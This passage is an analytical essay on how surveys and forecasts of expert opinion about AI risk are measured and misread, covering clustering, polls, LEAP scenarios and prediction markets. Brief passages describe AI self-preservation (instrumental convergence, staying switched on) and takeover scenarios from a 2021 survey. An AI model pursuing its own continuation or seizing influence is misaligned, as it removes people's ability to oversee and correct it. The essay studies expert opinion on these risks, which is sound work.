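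A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that experts fall into two groups. If five experts each gave the same number for "AIs will be tools" and "we can turn them off", with one expert at each number from 1 to 5, the correlation would be perfect, but the experts would be evenly spaced from full disagreement to full agreement.

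The table also shows that many people held beliefs from both viewpoints. If 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These respondents may have thought that catastrophe was less likely than the headlines suggest but still worth some researchers' attention. About 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, and this answer had little correlation with the others.

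The findings do support the weaker claim that experts' views on whether AI can be controlled are related to how soon, if ever, they want AGI built, whether or not the experts form two camps. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8.

### Does unfamiliarity make people sceptical?

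Field's most quoted finding concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The fourth step of the extinction doctrine relies on this idea. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A further 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

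People who knew these concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

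Learning the concepts could make people worried, or worried people could be more likely to read about them. Shared background might also explain the correlation, since a fellowship in AI safety selects people who care about the subject and then teaches them its vocabulary. In a sample this small, seven such people with extreme answers to both kinds of question could noticeably strengthen the correlation. Recalculating it without them would show how much they affect it.

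The reading test gives some evidence about cause, because Field assigned the texts at random. Three of the texts warned about technology, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Field takes this as a sign that worldviews are robust. The result is equally weak evidence for that and for the claim that learning has no effect, because only 87 people got past this part of the survey, roughly 22 for each text. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from studying a subject for a year.

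Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with its premises. But the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same data to argue the opposite, that people worry because they don't understand how current systems work. Many researchers hold a similar view. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 671 researchers in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

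Reported familiarity also depends on how the question is worded. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning specialists about AI safety, defined broadly to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. On average they reported moderate familiarity, and 68% wanted the field given higher priority. Field's respondents seem to have been less familiar with the specialised terms than with the ideas behind them. Half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most barely knew the term for the theory that predicts this.

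Field's survey shows that familiarity and concern are associated, but it can't establish whether familiarity causes concern, concerned people seek out the ideas, or a shared background leads to both. A campaign to teach sceptics about instrumental convergence would rely on the first explanation alone.

### Why cluster analysis always returns groups

A researcher who wanted to sort the respondents themselves would probably use cluster analysis. One common method, called k-means, works as follows:

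1. The researcher chooses the number of groups.
2. The program places a starting point, or centre, for each group.
3. It assigns every answer to the nearest centre.
4. It moves each centre to the average of the answers assigned to it.
5. It repeats the last two steps until no answer changes group.

None of these steps checks whether groups exist. A researcher who asks for two groups will get two, from almost any data.

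Suppose ten experts give the probability of some AI outcome as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If the two group centres start at 0% and 90%, the program puts the five lowest answers in one group and the five highest in the other. The centres then move to the group averages, 20% and 70%, and the program stops because no answer changes group.

Splitting the experts into two groups looks impressive by the usual measure, the share of variance it removes. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The ten answers have a mean of 45, and their squared distances from it add up to 8,250. The squared distances from each answer's own group mean add up to 2,000, so the split removes about 76% of the variance.

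No gap separates the two camps' answers, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that the camps, averaging 20% and 70%, account for three-quarters of the disagreement. The expert who said 40% is closer to the one who said 50%, in the other camp, than to most of the others in her own.

Dividing the experts into more groups raises the percentage of variance removed further. Three groups remove about 89%, five remove 97%, and ten groups of one expert each remove all of it. A high percentage therefore can't show how many groups exist, or whether any do.

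### Checks for real groups

The simplest check is to plot the answers and look for a gap. Suppose five experts had answered between 18% and 22% and another five between 68% and 72%. The group means would still be 20 and 70, but the split would now remove 99.7% of the variance, and the plot would show an empty space in the middle. In real surveys, people favor round numbers, so answers pile up at 5%, 10% and 50%, with few between them, and the spaces can look like divisions of opinion. With several questions, the gap has to appear in the combined answers, because two groups can overlap on every question and still be distinct.

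A second check is to repeat the analysis on slightly different samples. Researchers usually draw many new samples at random from the original respondents and see whether the same people are still grouped together. In the evenly spaced example, removing the answers of 80% and 90% moves the best split from between 40 and 50 to between 30 and 40, so the expert who said 40% changes camp although her opinion hasn't changed. If there were a wide gap between the camps, removing two people would leave everyone else in the same camp.

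The third check compares the result with what a single group would produce. An analyst can generate artificial answers from one continuous distribution, run the same program on them, and see how much variance the split removes. With a large number of answers, the best split in two removes 75% of the variance if they are spread evenly along a scale and about 64% if they follow a bell curve. The 76% in the example is almost the same as the figure for an even spread, so it is no evidence of camps.

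With small samples, these checks can also miss groups that exist. A hundred respondents might be enough to reveal two camps that are far apart, but could easily be too few to distinguish two that overlap.

### Optimists who give weight to disaster

The AI Impacts surveys, which have run since 2016, are much larger than Field's. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, such as human extinction. Each respondent could therefore give weight to several outcomes.

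Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Almost two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

The labels "optimist" and "worried" work badly as opposites, because many respondents fit both. Of the 68% who were net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to the worst outcomes, or about 33% of the whole sample. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least that chance, so more than half of the people who took such a disaster seriously by this standard were net optimists.

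AI Impacts' summary that there are few confident optimists or pessimists is a little too strong. Among net optimists, 52% (about 35% of the sample) gave extremely bad outcomes a less than 5% chance, and many people would call that confident. The 5% cutoff also matters, because some respondents may have entered 5% to avoid ruling anything out, without having a considered estimate.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, reports a survey from December 2024. Its results should replace the older ones where they are comparable. Portfolio reports that the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and that the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's article doesn't break the results down by net optimists and pessimists, so the 48% and 59% figures are still from 2023.

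The mean is higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. Those answers could come from a separate group of alarmed researchers or from the long tail of a single distribution. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 10% but less than 25%, so the answers are at least somewhat spread out.

Smaller and more recent polls also find people with mixed expectations. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of these researchers, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 12% held both views.

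People can also be hopeful about one danger and worried about another. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to classify the conclusions that speakers reached about AI risk in recorded episodes. Of 1,047 conclusions that covered more than one topic, 174, or about 17%, expressed different attitudes to different topics. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, for example, argued that present dangers come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from AI being too capable. The paper classifies him as optimistic about extinction risk and pessimistic about reliability. Anyone who gave him a single label would have to decide which danger matters more.

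### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

Two panels can have the same average even when their members' answers are very different. Suppose every member of one panel gives catastrophe a 10% chance, while on another panel of 100 people, ten are certain that it will happen and ninety are certain that it won't. Both averages are 10%, but the first panel needs better evidence about the risk, and the second needs to find out why ten of its members are so sure.

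The two kinds of spread can be measured exactly for an event that either happens or doesn't. If a person gives the event probability *p*, their uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The average of this over the panel measures the doubt within people, and the variance of their probabilities measures the disagreement between them. The two add up to the uncertainty of the panel's average forecast, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when that average is 10%. This is all doubt within people in the first panel and all disagreement in the second.

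In a third panel, half the members say 5% and half say 15%. These two groups are perfectly separate and would pass every check for clusters, but disagreement between members accounts for only 0.0025 of the total of 0.09, or about 3%. The other 97% is each member's own doubt about the future. Calling the groups sceptics and alarmists would correctly identify who is more worried but greatly exaggerate how much their disagreement matters.

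Public debates usually feature people with extreme views. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Their average is about 50%, but nearly all of that uncertainty comes from their disagreement, since each is almost certain of his own answer. Most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave answers well away from both. A journalist who invites one guest from each end therefore gives viewers a fair idea of the range of opinion but a poor idea of what most researchers think.

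The order of the bars in a chart can hide the same distinction. Grace and colleagues plotted 800 randomly selected respondents as vertical bars, ordered from most to least optimistic by a weighted sum of their five probabilities. Each bar shows a person's full answer, but its position depends only on that sum. If good and bad outcomes have equal and opposite weights, someone who gives utopia and extinction a 50% chance each has the same score as someone certain that the effects will be neutral. These two people would want very different policies, but a cluster analysis of the scores would group them together, while an analysis of all five probabilities would probably separate them.

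Published averages can mislead in the same way. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 experts in the Delphi study from late 2025 spread probability over both moderate and catastrophic levels of harm. IDM takes this to mean that the experts were unsure about the scale of the harm. If the pattern appears only in the panel's average, however, it could also mean that some experts firmly expected moderate harm and others firmly expected catastrophe, and individual answers would be needed to tell which it was.

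### Groups created by the survey

Some apparent camps come from the way researchers ask their questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of two versions of a question about when high-level machine intelligence would become feasible. Half gave the years by which they thought it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. An analyst who pooled the answers without knowing about the two versions might have mistaken this effect of the question format for a split between an early camp and a late camp.

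The size of a camp can also change with the question. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes when dividing 100% among the five possibilities. When asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. Portfolio mentions another study, of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. People can think a risk is real without naming it as their main concern, so a "worried camp" could include about half of respondents or only a few percent, depending on which question defines it.

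Recruitment can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the audience at a Harvard event with the researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while the researchers' average on a similar question was 16.2%. Pooling the two samples would produce something like two groups, divided mainly by how people were recruited. Field's sample has this problem to a lesser degree, because it combines conference authors with members of an AI safety fellowship.

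The AI Impacts sample also leaves people out. For the 2024 round, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. Researchers at frontier laboratories are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team drew its list from. If these researchers hold distinctive views, the survey could miss a whole camp.

The answers about policy look more like a continuum. In 2023, respondents chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic. About 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". If they had split into one camp for faster progress and one for slower, few should have chosen the current speed. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. These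 figures are consistent with three equal camps, but also with an even spread of views divided into thirds.

Numerical scales can also omit a real group. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. An analyst who clustered the numbers would have to drop the third group as missing data, although its position is probably the clearest.

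### Studies that test for groups

Latent class analysis deals with some of these problems. The researcher assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that people in the same class have the same probability of giving each answer. A program estimates the size of each class and its typical answers. The researcher then compares models with one class, two classes, three and so on, using a score that improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with extra classes. Unlike k-means, this method lets the researcher find that one class is enough.

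*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) used this method to group PhD researchers by their attitudes to AI in research. It started with a small number of classes and added more until the score stopped improving, which gave four. One class was comfortable using AI to follow and summarise the literature, but much less comfortable using it to write papers, analyse data or design experiments. The smaller classes had more consistent attitudes across tasks, though these varied in strength.

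*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) also found four classes, in a survey of 5,255 members of the US public:

- Concerned Pragmatists, 42.8%
- Extreme Alarm, 29.1%
- Moderate Skeptics, 17.5%
- AI Ambivalent, 10.6%

Some of these names sound like points on a single scale of worry. This is a common difficulty with latent classes, because a four-class model can approximate a smooth gradient by cutting it into four steps. If the classes were only steps on a gradient, they would come in the same order on every question, but in this study they don't. The Extreme Alarm class was the most concerned about AI in general but had only an intermediate opinion of AI driving, while the Moderate Skeptics were highly sceptical of it. The answers seem to vary along at least two dimensions, though that doesn't prove that the public divides into four naturally separate groups.

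Neither study sampled AI experts, and there appear to be no studies of experts' views on AI's future that use latent class analysis or Q methodology. In Q methodology, participants rank a set of statements against one another, and the researcher looks for people with similar rankings. It would be a good way to identify which viewpoints exist, because it compares whole patterns of belief. But it usually relies on a few dozen deliberately chosen participants, so it can't show how common each viewpoint is.

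Unlike latent class analysis, factor analysis explains correlated answers by a small number of continuous dimensions, such as general worry about AI, and gives each person a position on them. It starts from correlations like Field's, which are compatible with either one such dimension or two camps. The fairest test would be to fit both kinds of model to the same experts' answers and compare how well they predict the answers of people left out of the analysis. Until somebody does this, the experts' mixed beliefs, the many answers in the middle categories and the large share of optimists who give weight to the possibility of disaster all favour one or more gradients over separate camps.

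## Putting probabilities on a set of scenarios

Asking survey respondents to divide 100% among the scenarios can record the doubts that camp labels leave out. It also makes respondents weigh the scenarios against each other, since raising one probability means lowering another.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks several questions of this kind in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, answer the same questions.

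### When a camp grows but opinions barely move

LEAP has asked one of these questions twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. Panelists divide 100% among the levels of a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, to show how likely they think AI is to be at each level in 2040. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, as a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, as a technology of the millennium. The rise of humans is at level 10.

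*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among experts who answered both times, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The average level these experts expected rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, so grouping them into camps by their most likely level would exaggerate how much their views changed. An expert who moves from 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 to the reverse switches camps, even though each probability has changed by only one percentage point.

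About a quarter of participants also shifted their forecast by more than a full level, 15% upwards and 11% downwards, but these shifts partly cancelled out in the averages. Level 8 was the top choice of just over half the matched experts in 2026, but the panel's experts gave it an average probability of only 35%. They gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

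LEAP's first survey also described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The same institute used scenarios with the same names and very similar content in a separate survey about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the second set with these examples.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI reduces years of research to months or days |
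| **Freelance software jobs** | AI handles half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance engineer |
| **Robots** | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

Both surveys ask what AI will be able to do, regardless of how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a person doing the same work.

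LEAP's experts gave an average of 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Their median for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%. Murphy and colleagues use averages here because when each expert's answers add up to 100%, the averages do too, but the medians may not. If three experts each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%.

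Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The last column of the table shows the range that contains the middle half of answers about rapid progress.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% |

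A fourth group, made up of 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, also considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. Views differed far more within groups than between them. The middle half of the AI specialists gave slow progress probabilities from 16.5% to 60%, so it would be misleading to present any single figure as "the AI specialists' view".

The samples are small and unusual. The institute contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished a survey that took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but not the other groups' results.

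### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's general level of progress. It didn't ask how likely each scenario was, but Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as probabilities. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal showed why the percentage of panelists expected to choose a scenario can differ from the scenario's probability.

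A panelist scored on how well she predicts the panel's vote may do best by giving a number other than her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. If the survey penalises the square of her error, as titotal says LEAP does, her best answer is her average forecast of the vote, which is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24%. If it penalised the size of the error itself, her best answer would be 10%, the vote she expects in four cases out of five.

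Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, which says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The report now matches the question that was asked, but the correction can't show how the panelists understood it.

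The institute asked about votes because in 2030 it can count them and score everyone's forecast, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, also argued that asking about votes gets useful information from stubborn people, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict what his colleagues will say. titotal accepted the case for scoring but pointed out that a 50% answer could come from someone who trusts the panel and is torn about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random. He suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

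The economic survey asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. This is closer to an ordinary probability, so LEAP's 23% and the economists' 14% measure different things. In the example above, asking about votes raised the figure for an unlikely scenario, so the wording may explain part of the gap. The two surveys also had different respondents and took place at different times.

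### How slow is "slow"?

Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first noticing the error, had already criticised the survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). In LEAP's slow scenario, AI can also resolve most customer complaints, plan and book a family holiday, and make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Bouchard thought this much progress very unlikely by 2030. But the question had no "none of these" option, so anyone who expected AI not to improve had to choose "slow".

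A LEAP author replied that "best match" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that panelists could understand this. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The scenario therefore struck some readers as too ambitious and others as out of date. Murphy and colleagues also describe it inconsistently, in one passage as a plateau near current abilities and in another as AI that is widely useful but not transformative.

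The 28% for slow progress is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI stagnates. Bouchard also suspected that the scenarios anchored panelists, leading them to treat the lowest one as the least progress they could reasonably expect. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a set of scenarios that starts with no progress. If that half gave rapid progress a lower average probability than the other half did, the choice of scenarios would have influenced the forecast.

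### What people expect within each scenario

Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts that assume each scenario. These conditional forecasts separate two disagreements that camp labels usually combine, one about how capable AI will become and one about what capable AI would do to the economy.

Economists' median forecast for annual US growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. The AI specialists' median forecasts were 3.0% and 5.3%. Economists explained their modest forecasts mainly by noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

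The economists expected 59.2% of US adults to be in the labour force in 2050 after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, compared with 62.6% at the start of 2025. Anyone who disagrees with the 14% probability they gave rapid progress can keep these conditional forecasts and use different probabilities. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress lowers expected participation in 2050 by about 0.4 points, though this is approximate because the forecasts are medians.

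Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from differences over the pace of progress. Cunningham had earlier argued the opposite, that forecasters largely agree on the economics and disagree about whether such AI will arrive. If the new result is right, a "fast" and a "slow" camp would each contain people who disagree about growth and jobs, and a finance ministry that sorted its advisers by AI timelines would learn little about which of them expect mass unemployment.

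### Betting on the Five Worlds

Users of two forecasting sites have put probabilities on the Five Worlds. On 7 November 2025, 245 people had forecast on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Manifold, where people trade with play money, has two markets on the subject: the one that moderators will settle in 2150, and Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

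| World | Metaculus, 7 November 2025 | Manifold, moderators' market, 15 December 2025 | Manifold, second market, 25 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 26.0% together with Paperclipalypse | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 30.6% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.4% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 19.0% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | (included above) | 7% | 30% |

The Metaculus figures were fairly steady. On 18 October, Metaculus had shown 29.9% for Futurama, 26.3% for AI-Dystopia and 18.3% for Singularia.

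The two Manifold markets put the probability of human extinction at 7% and 30%. These prices are nearly seven months apart, so traders may have changed their minds in between. But Futurama and AI-Dystopia each have the same probability in both markets, and the two extreme worlds combined have 45% and 49%. Traders in the two markets seem to roughly agree on how much AI will change civilization but disagree strongly on whether the result will be good.

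Metaculus and the moderators' market are only about five weeks apart, and they differ most on AI-Dystopia and Singularia. The settlement date may be one reason. Metaculus settles its question in 2050, which gives AI a century less to transform the world, so forecasters there should put more on the moderate worlds. They put 55% on them, compared with 45% in the moderators' market. But the settlement date doesn't obviously explain why Metaculus users assign 44% of that share to AI-Dystopia and Manifold traders only 20%. The difference could come from who takes part, or from what people count as a bad future.

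The wording leaves a lot open, as traders' questions show. Under the moderators' market, one asked whether AI-Fizzle would include a world war that stopped people from building superintelligence. Another asked what happens if there are several godlike AIs, "some benevolent and some less so". In the second market, somebody asked whether concentrated wealth and power counted as AI-Dystopia, and whether it would still count if AI were only one of several causes. A third of these ambiguous cases could easily be more likely than a world that fits a scenario's definition perfectly.

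A further problem with the second market is that its creator plans to use its prices as a guide when deciding the answer. He calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". He may override the prices if they look mistaken or manipulated, and may split the payout in a borderline case.

Traders also have little reason to correct a bad price when the payout is distant. In the second market, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can pay 70 for a claim that returns 100 if extinction doesn't happen. That is a profit of 43%, but over about 125 years it comes to only 0.3% a year. At the 7% price in the other market, the same bet earns about 0.06% a year. Traders who expect extinction can't hope to collect. When somebody asked why anyone would buy, the answer was that the price might rise later, so a purchase can be a bet on other traders' opinions.

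Trading is also thin. The moderators' market had 77 traders and a total volume of 9,931 units of play money, about a fifth of which came from a single purchase of 2,000 units. The second market had 69 traders. Their figures are best treated as small polls of people who chose to take part, and neither should be quoted alone, because one is 7% and the other is 30%.

### Do pessimists expect the same disaster?

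People who give the same probability of catastrophe may expect it to happen in different ways. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that tested this among researchers in AI safety and governance, the people most often counted as pessimists. They invited 135 researchers, and 75 answered. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios had led to it.

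In one scenario, a single superintelligent AI takes control. In another, many AI systems seek influence until people can no longer restrain them. In a third, AI pursues easily measured targets, such as profits or reported crime, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they really want, even though no AI seizes power. The survey also included war and deliberate misuse, and allowed for other scenarios.

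Because respondents assume the catastrophe happens, a researcher who gives it a 2% chance can answer as easily as one who gives it 80%. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett recommended exploring further scenarios. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show which dangers researchers consider most likely now, but it is good evidence that researchers can share a fear of AI without agreeing on what the danger is.

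Different AI risks call for different policies. Screening synthetic DNA orders might prevent a terrorist from using AI to make a pathogen, but it wouldn't stop companies from slowly handing their decisions to machines. A count of pessimists would show support for action, but not which policies they favor.

LEAP's panelists also make similar forecasts for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expect AI agents to let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more people.

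### The case against attaching numbers

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there without being told which was more probable. The Government Office for Science didn't give probabilities for its sets of scenarios either. Its first set left out eight coherent combinations, so anyone assigning probabilities that add up to 100% would need to include an "anything else" option.

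Climate researchers have already debated whether to put probabilities on scenarios. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published a large set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, which it presented as equally sound and without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, users would make their own, less informed estimates.

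Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, while the future of a society happens once and depends on people's choices. They feared that assigning probabilities to such a future would make expert opinion look like knowledge and hide the real uncertainty.

Schneider's prediction about users is plausible for AI, and resembles the worry that newcomers would weight the Five Worlds equally. With equal weights, the probability of an outcome depends on how many scenarios include it. If Aaronson and Barak had split Singularia into two worlds, one with virtual reality and one without, a reader who weighted all six worlds equally would have given friendly superintelligence a 33% chance instead of 20%.

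Groups that refuse to publish probabilities still judge likelihood when they choose scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations that it found implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability close to zero. It acknowledges that people can judge plausibility differently, and it asked outside experts to look for futures it had missed. But a reader who thinks a discarded future is likely can't simply give it more weight, because it isn't in the set.

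The reply to Schneider has a weaker argument about repetition than about human choice. Forecasters can give probabilities for events that happen only once, and others can check their record over many such events. But a small group's estimates can look more reliable than they are. A workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with four scenarios set in 2030 and had around 20 participants, but on average only five or six of them forecast each question. Its report includes a warning not to treat the results as fully authoritative, which people will miss if they see only a quoted percentage. Another difficulty is that a vivid, detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one.

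Probabilities are harder to assign when scenarios depend on human choices. A government that asks for the probability of an international AI treaty is partly asking what it will do itself. Conditional forecasts avoid some of this problem. Karger and colleagues asked people to estimate how six policies would affect growth and employment, both overall and after rapid AI progress, without asking how likely governments were to adopt them. A ministry could likewise ask what would follow from each of its possible decisions, and assign probabilities only to things it can't decide, such as whether a new training method will work. But if a country could ban or subsidise the most advanced AI, the pace of progress would also depend partly on its own decisions.

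## What opposing groups find when they work through their disagreement

Two people can give very different probabilities for the same scenario without knowing why they differ. A few projects have tried to find out by having opponents question one another at length.

The Forecasting Research Institute began studying this disagreement with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. AI specialists and superforecasters worked together on forecasts of threats to humanity, with an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about AI's next few years. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that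 they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups, which were chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics had each given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation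 that paid for the study, then through a wider search.

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them later questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. Everyone debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of them and about an hour each on four more detailed questions. They estimated how likely each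 event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the institute calculated how likely each person implied a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
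| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

After two months, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher probability than the most worried sceptic. The gap between the medians had shrunk by about a fifth, but little of that change can be attributed to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without debating, so the effects of the debate and the news can't be separated.

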